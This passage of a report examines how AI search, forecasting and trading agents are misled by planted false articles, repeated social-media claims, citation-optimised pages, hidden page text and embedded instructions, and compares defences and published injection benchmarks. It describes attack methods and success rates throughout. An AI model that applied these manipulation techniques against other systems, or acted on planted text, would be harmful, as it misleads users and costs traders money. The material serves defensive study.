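Repetition reversed this ranking. The researchers set one government source against a claim from social media and presented the claim in three ways:

| How the social-media claim appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Twice, both times from the same user | 30 points |
| Twice, from two different users | 34 points |
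| Once, with both users named | 6 points |

By Bayes' rule, repeating one user's claim should change nothing, and a second user's claim should carry the same weight however the page is laid out. The models instead responded strongly to repeated text and only weakly to an additional source. Telling them to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training combined with a credibility prompt cut the effect by almost 80% in one small model.

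The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so current systems may do better. The result still matters for AI search, where a page can easily appear several times under different addresses. Recognising ten rewrites of the same press release is harder than removing exact duplicates, which is simple.

A strong preference for reputable sources can also cause problems. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences for particular sources sometimes completely outweighed what the sources said, and that prompts often failed to correct this. If a model trusts a name that much, a fabricator has good reason to imitate it. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tests 13 models against attacks that include faked trust signals, and counts an attack as harmful when the agent endorses the manipulated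 content to its user.

### Whether models account for motives

Most people discount a recommendation from someone who is earning a commission. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models do the same. They compared the models with a mathematical model of a rational listener, who assumes that a speaker wants to maximise

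*λ* × (listener's benefit) + (1 − *λ*) × (speaker's benefit)

where *λ* is 1 for a purely generous speaker and 0 for a purely selfish one. A listener who knows that *λ* is low and the commission is high should learn little from the recommendation.

The researchers used short scenarios about finance, property and medicine, varying how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker stood to gain. GPT-4o's judgements correlated at 0.91 with those of the rational listener. Reasoning models did worse, at about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. When DeepSeek-R1 was advising a user instead of deciding for itself, its correlation was slightly negative.

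The researchers then gave three models the transcripts of 300 sponsored adverts from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations fell below 0.2. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives significantly improved 8 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, but the highest correlation was only 0.31.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' vigilance breaks down in realistic settings, partly because longer transcripts distract them, which fits their finding that the models did better on shorter adverts. But every channel in this test was paid, whereas some speakers in the scenarios had nothing to gain. A narrower range of incentives tends to lower a correlation even if the listener is just as careful. The test also compares each model's view of a product with that model's own ratings of trust and incentives, so it measures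 consistency and can't show whether the model was right about the product.

### Planted articles in forecasting

Forecasting systems are a good test of how models weigh evidence because they give probabilities that can later be checked against outcomes. Lu and Zhang planted articles in a collection of 17.4 million news stories and had systems built on small open models answer 500 questions with known outcomes. One article moved 56% of the eligible forecasts across the 50% line in the attacker's direction, and ten moved 89%. Running the same system again moved 12%. The control with balanced articles used five per question, so the single-article result has no matching control.

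In one of the largest shifts, five false articles raised the forecast probability of the cryptocurrency company Tether becoming insolvent from 15% to 95%. That shift would be reasonable for five independent articles, each about two and a half times as likely to appear if Tether was heading for insolvency as if it was not. But one attacker produced all five, so treating them as independent would be a serious mistake.

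Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores an article's source, because the named publisher made no difference to the articles' effect. The system's design may be partly responsible. A model first reduces each article to at most eight bullet points and isn't instructed to keep the publisher's name, so the label may never have reached the step that produces the forecast. That would also explain why source labels mattered in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, where they appeared directly above the facts.

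Lu and Zhang also tried a more cautious forecaster, with a stricter relevance filter and instructions to be sceptical of single-source reports. The planted articles moved its forecasts slightly further than the original forecaster's. The filter removed more real articles than false ones because the false ones had been written to match the question. Asking a model to be sceptical helps little if most of what it then reads comes from the attacker.

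Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, ran a similar attack on newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. One false article, placed first among five passages, reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had pointed the other way, compared with 17% when the system was simply rerun. On questions about sports, politics and the economy, it reversed 74%. Larger models are therefore no protection once the article reaches them.

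A false article changed 64% of stock decisions, while a real article in the same position changed 22%. The researchers attribute the difference to the fabrication. Relevance seems a more likely cause, because they wrote each false article to push a particular forecast in a particular direction, while the real articles were other news from the same period. A true report of an equally dramatic event should change the forecast too. Whether the models were wrong to follow the false articles depends on how often such reports are false, and the models had no information about that.

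When Zhang and Stadie showed four models each passage separately and asked whether it was fabricated, the models flagged 98% of the false passages and 46% of the real ones. One passage in five was false, so a flagged passage had about a 35% chance of being false. If only one in 100 were false, which might be closer to the rate in an ordinary news feed, the chance would be about 2%. Deleting every flagged passage would therefore discard a lot of real news.

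The paper's conclusion that the models can't tell false articles from real ones is too strong. Only about 1% of the passages the models did not flag were false. When told that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models picked it 94% of the time. They seem to detect something useful but flag passages too readily. They may be detecting the style of AI-written text, which would be little help against a real article with one altered figure.

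The models also rarely used this ability unprompted. In forecasts based on a single search, they gave the false event as a reason in 95% of their written explanations and questioned whether it had happened in only 6%. When two false articles argued for opposite outcomes, the models noted the conflict in their explanations but still gave confident forecasts in one direction. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found a similar weakness in earlier models, whose confidence tended to fall when given conflicting evidence, but not by a statistically significant amount.

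Checking forecasts against outcomes may not reveal that false articles swayed them. In Zhang and Stadie's study, average accuracy barely changed, because the false articles pushed some forecasts towards the right answer and others away from it. In Lu and Zhang's study, accuracy got much worse when false articles argued that an event would happen, but improved slightly when they argued that it wouldn't. Only 15% of the events happened, so an attacker arguing for "no" usually pushed the forecast in the right direction.

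Even when a system notices that evidence is weak, its rules may prevent it from acting on it. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt a leading forecasting system in which ten agents search for news and a supervisor reviews their forecasts. In 29% of the attacked runs, the supervisor noted that the event was supported by a single report or was missing from other coverage. But it could replace the agents' average only if it was highly confident in its own forecast, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

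## System designs that limit what a suspect text can do

The rules in Zhang and Stadie's forecasting system usually kept its supervisor from acting on doubts about the evidence. Better rules can limit the damage from a false report even when a model treats the report as true.

### What a filter can learn from the text

The obvious defence is a filter that inspects each item before the agent reads it, but most such filters look for commands. Wang and Saxena point out that established defences against prompt injection target text that tries to override a model's instructions, which a false report of an arrest does not do.

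A filter for false news has a harder job. Suppose a true and a false report of an overnight arrest have the same length, tone and kind of named source. A filter that sees only the text has to treat them alike, so for reports of this form

share of fakes blocked = share of genuine reports blocked

A filter that judges one item at a time, with no outside information, cannot separate fake news from real news that looks the same. If it stops 60% of the fakes, it also stops about 60% of the real news. This holds only as far as the two kinds of text look alike. Zhang and Stadie's models detected some difference, though they also flagged nearly half of the real passages.

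Attack success alone is a poor measure of a defence, since a filter that blocks everything cuts it to zero. Wang and Saxena propose comparing defences at the same false-positive rate, meaning the share of genuine items a defence wrongly blocks or discounts. Suppose one filter cuts attack success to 10% but blocks 40% of real news, while another cuts it to 30% and blocks 2%. To tell which is better, researchers would have to loosen the first filter until it also blocks 2% of real news, then measure attack success again.

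The choice of genuine items used to test a filter also matters. If a filter blocks 60% of breaking news and nothing else, and one item in 100 is breaking news, its overall false-positive rate is only 0.6%. That figure would be very misleading to a trader who relies on breaking news.

### Three analysts and an aggregator

Wang and Saxena also tested whether a team of agents resists false news better than a single agent. They built three teams, a chain, a star and a debate, each ending with the same trading rules as before. In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to the trader. In the star, three analysts covering fundamentals, technical indicators and sentiment report to an aggregator, which writes one assessment for the trader. In the debate, three analysts exchange views for two rounds, and the trader acts on the full record.

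The researchers attacked each team 200 times, using eight stocks and one text for each technique. They counted only changes of action, so these rates aren't comparable with the 62% in the main experiment.

| Planted text | Single agent | Chain | Star | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single false fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Claimed change in sentiment | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Selected evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
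| Fake indicator panel | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Several supposed sources | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

According to the paper, the aggregator compares the claim with the other analysts' assessments and the real indicators, then gives the trader a hedged summary. In the debate, the analysts repeat the claim to one another until it looks like a consensus. The false story appeared in at least one intermediate agent's output in every run of all three teams, so the star didn't remove it, but the star's trader read a more cautious version and declined to act. This fits the earlier finding that false news worked less often when the text called it unconfirmed.

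The first scoring compared every team with the single agent's decision on clean news, so a team that hardly ever trades would also look resistant. The researchers therefore worked out what each team would have done on clean news and rescored the same runs against those decisions. The star's rate rose only from 9% to 9.5%, while the chain's rose to 31% and the debate's to 84%. On clean news the star made the same decision as the single agent for all eight stocks, but only one of those decisions was a trade, so the check can rule out that the star is very passive but not that it is slightly passive.

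It also can't show how the star would treat a true report of an arrest. The paper reports a false-positive rate of about zero for the star, but measured it on the ordinary feed. If a real arrest produced a report in the same words, before prices had moved, the star would receive the same input as in the attack and would presumably ignore it just as often, about 88% of the time. By the paper's own argument about filters, the aggregator can't distinguish false reports of an arrest from true ones, so it makes the agent slower to act on any dramatic report.

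That may be a sensible policy for an ordinary investor, but it is a serious drawback for someone who trades on breaking news, and the experiment didn't measure it. The fake indicator panels are different because the real indicators contradict them, so the drop from 88% to 3% probably reflects some ability to detect a lie.

### Other ways to combine agents

Sua and colleagues found that a team with separate analysts coped much better than a single agent when few of the posts they read were false, and only a little better when most were. They also tried three other ways of combining the analysts' views. The first used two coordinators that discussed their conclusions with each other. In the second, one coordinator was told to look only for good news and the other only for bad. The third used three coordinators with overlapping assignments, and a fourth that gave less weight to outliers.

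These are the changes in return, in percentage points, when 75% of the posts were false and negative:

| Design | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.4 | −4.7 |
| Analysts, one coordinator | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Two coordinators | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| Good-news and bad-news coordinators | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Three overlapping coordinators | −0.8 | −0.7 |

The paper reports that the ranking of designs was stable across the two models, with the single agent the most fragile, but with Qwen the basic team lost more than the single agent did. Adding agents is evidently not enough, and the step that combines their views seems to matter more. The test covered one stock for one month, and the attacker never adapted. A team that ignored social media would also have scored well, whether or not the posts were true.

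This test is more encouraging than the star because the false posts reached only the social-media analyst, while the news and fundamentals analysts had their own clean sources. Wang and Saxena's three analysts all read the same feed.

Na and colleagues compared four team structures and concluded that none is inherently robust. In their tests, majority voting helped only while the compromised agents were too few to win the vote, and a compromised final agent overrode all the others. The override is less of a worry with public posts, because the attacker had to tamper with an agent's prompt, which a post can't do.

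The limits of voting apply to ordinary false news as well. If three agents are each misled with probability *p*, independently of one another, the majority is wrong with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

This is 22% when *p* is 30%, but 84% when *p* is 75%, so voting makes things worse when a lie fools most agents. If the same post fools all three agents, as is likely when they share a model and a feed, voting leaves the 30% unchanged.

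### Checking the page and separating the sources

A program can catch hidden text by comparing what a browser displays with what an extractor passes on. Khodayari and colleagues used this comparison to measure how many instructions were hidden, but did not test it as a defence. It would stop the white-on-white command on the Ostrell page. However, it requires a full browser for every page and would flag some harmless pale text. A site might also show an automated browser a page without the instruction, so the researchers reloaded pages in an ordinary browser when an instruction seemed to have vanished.

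Keeping the page's structure takes fewer resources, and it made models less likely to follow planted commands in the summarisation trials. Nobody has shown that it does the same for agents that can act. Neither method protects against an invented laboratory test written in ordinary visible text.

Answering from each source separately can limit the effect of a visible lie. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, describe an earlier system, RobustRAG, that does this and then combines the answers. In the simplest version the answers are votes. Suppose that seven of ten pages say the Ostrell's seal lasts a year and three say five years. Replacing one of the seven with a false page makes the vote six to four, and replacing two makes it a tie. The majority answer is safe as long as

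2 × (number of pages replaced) < (original lead)

If the model answers from each of ten pages separately and the system takes the majority answer, a planted command on one page can't affect how the model reads the other nine. But the system has to run the model ten times, may miss answers that combine facts from several pages, and rejects a correct answer if only one page supports it.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) uses small groups of texts instead of single pages. It retrieves eight texts, samples several groups of three, and combines the results using a method designed to resist corrupted groups. By default, its experiments poison 20% of the texts, rounded down, or one of the eight. A random group then avoids the false text 62.5% of the time. With two false texts, the figure drops to 36%, so most groups contain at least one. Defences of this kind depend on honest pages outnumbering false ones, but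 an attacker can often publish many false pages.

### Provenance, corroboration and caps

Wang and Saxena earlier reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found none that both verifies where a news item came from and checks it against other outlets. They now recommend doing both and limiting what the agent can do. They have tested only one of their recommendations, the aggregator.

The strictest provenance rule is for an agent to act only on claims that the issuer has attested, such as a company's filing with the SEC. This would keep the agent from acting on an invented resignation posted on X. It would also make the agent ignore most true early reports, and little of the necessary infrastructure exists outside official filings. A signature also proves only who issued a claim. The false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House came from the Associated Press's real account, and an annual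 report reworded to score better with sentiment software is still authentic.

Corroboration means waiting until independent sources agree. It would stop a single planted post, but it requires extra model calls and a delay during which the chance to profit from real news may disappear. The program also has to trace where each outlet got the story, which is difficult when an article doesn't name its source. During the 2025 tariff rumour, a program that only required two major outlets could have counted CNBC and Reuters as separate sources, although Reuters was citing CNBC.

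A cap limits how much one unverified item can change the agent's holdings, and Wang and Saxena suggest requiring stronger evidence for larger trades. With a cap of 10% of its buying power, the simulated trading agent would place a $2,000 order after an attack instead of a $16,000 one, and 10,000 such agents would place orders totaling $20 million instead of $160 million. The cap also reduces profit whenever the news is true.

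The cap should cover all unverified items together, since otherwise eight false posts could rebuild the original $16,000 position. It can't help when a false report makes the agent cancel a purchase, because there is no trade to limit. The cap would also do almost nothing to lower the attack success rate, since the decision still changes, so a fair test would measure the money at risk. Na and colleagues likewise found that the share of changed decisions was a poor guide to financial losses.

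Wang and Saxena also suggest making each trade smaller when the agent is less confident in the claim. This is riskier than a fixed cap because a text can also raise the model's confidence, as the hidden phrase in Rizvani and colleagues' headlines did. Wang and Saxena expect developers to adopt caps and confidence-based trades first because they need little new infrastructure. The cap looks like the best of the untested designs because it works even when the system doesn't detect the lie. A spending limit can protect shopping agents in a similar way, though it wouldn't stop small thefts like the $3 licence scam.

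### Defences for AI search

A page rewritten to attract citations may contain no command and no false statement, so most of these checks would miss it. Li and colleagues tested two simple defences. For each question, they gave a search system ten pages, one of them rewritten with a GEO method, and a ranking program chose five for the model. Without a defence, 50.3% of answers used the rewritten page as a source. Filtering out pages with unusually predictable or unpredictable wording barely changed the rate, to 50.0%. Adding a fixed warning about manipulated sources cut it to 47.0%. The warning worked best on GPT-5.5, but it also made that model use much less of the evidence from other pages.

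GEO Defender has two parts. The first retrains the ranking program on examples so that it places an original page and other relevant pages above the rewritten version. The second adds notes to the model's prompt about which sources to rely on. A language model writes these notes by comparing answers that resisted manipulation with answers that were manipulated or ignored too many good sources.

Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, GEO Defender cut the average rate to 6.2%. The 616 test cases covered seven GEO methods, four of which had played no part in building the defence. Use of the other pages was 94% of its level in answers based entirely on unaltered pages, compared with 88% without the defence. Each part helped separately on GPT-5.5:

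| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page | Use of other pages, relative to clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 90% |
| Retrained ranking | 10% | 99% |
| Notes in the prompt | 10% | 78% |
| Both | 5% | 87% |

Using the retrained ranking alone seems the better choice, since adding the notes lowers attack success by five percentage points but loses twelve percentage points of useful evidence.

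The low rates may also be too low. Five of the ten pages reach the model, and it could reasonably have used the original version of the rewritten page in many of its answers. If so, a rate of 6.2% means that GEO Defender nearly removes the page rather than just canceling the advantage of rewriting.

Demoting a manipulator's page would be fair, but according to the paper, optimisation and manipulation differ in intent, not in mechanism. An honest kettle seller who hired a GEO agency to add statistics and quotations would probably be demoted too. The 94% figure doesn't capture this harm, because it measures the use of pages that nobody rewrote for the test. The relevant false-positive rate is the share of honestly rewritten pages that the system demotes, and it could be almost as high as the share of attacks the system stops.

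### Published resistance to embedded instructions

AI companies train their models to resist embedded instructions and add safeguards around them. Under OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the companies' public rules for model behavior, a model should treat instructions it finds in documents and tool results as information, not orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the results of OpenAI's own tests in August 2026. Schneier on Security quotes results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company behind the hijacking competition.

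| Model | Gray Swan, success within 15 attempts | OpenAI's tests, average success of indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

The two tests rank OpenAI's three models in opposite orders. Luna is the weakest against Gray Swan's attacks and the strongest in OpenAI's tests. A buyer who saw only one set of results would choose the model that did worst in the other.

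In Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against Sol succeeds 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeds 20% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent 3.1% chance, the figure for 15 attempts would be 38%. Sol's failures are therefore probably concentrated in certain situations, where an attacker could succeed far more often than 3.1% of the time.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in Anthropic's 129 test scenarios. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.8%, by the same calculation as for the arrest story, and new attacks may differ from the ones Anthropic tried. Anthropic says in its system card, a report that accompanies a model's release, that resistance to prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing improved more than any other part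 of agent safety.

Much of the protection can come from outside the model. In late 2025, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in browser environments, giving an attacker that adapted to its failures 100 attempts in each. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. According to VentureBeat, attacks hijacked a later browser agent, running on Opus 4.8, 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. A developer who uses the same model without those safeguards shouldn't expect the same results.

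Later Claude models have kept improving. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card of Mythos 5.1's successor, released in November, so the figures in the table are a little behind the newest models.

Google has published much less. VentureBeat's June 2026 comparison listed no injection figures from Google for its Gemini 3 models. An older Gray Swan benchmark tested Gemini 3 Pro, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates as high as 92% for that model and GPT-5.1. In the same benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 63% of the time within 100 attempts.

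### Why these figures don't cover false news

In these tests, an attack succeeds when the agent follows an instruction in the planted text. An agent that sells its shares after reading about an invented arrest hasn't followed one, so the sale would not count as a failure. The companies' rule about treating documents as information doesn't help either, because a false news report already looks like information.

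A model that rarely falls for prompt injections can still be strongly swayed by false evidence. Sonnet 5 did well in Gray Swan's benchmark, but it was also among the models in Zhang and Stadie's experiment, where one false article was usually enough to reverse a stock forecast. The two tests measure different things, so a company can't use results from the first to estimate results on the second.

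Some attacks fall between the two categories. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of those models' system card, notes that Mythos 5.1 became more resistant to indirect injection but was relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. A web page might falsely state that the user has already approved a payment, without telling the agent to do anything. A payment system that checks its own record of approvals would stop that transaction even if the model believed the page.
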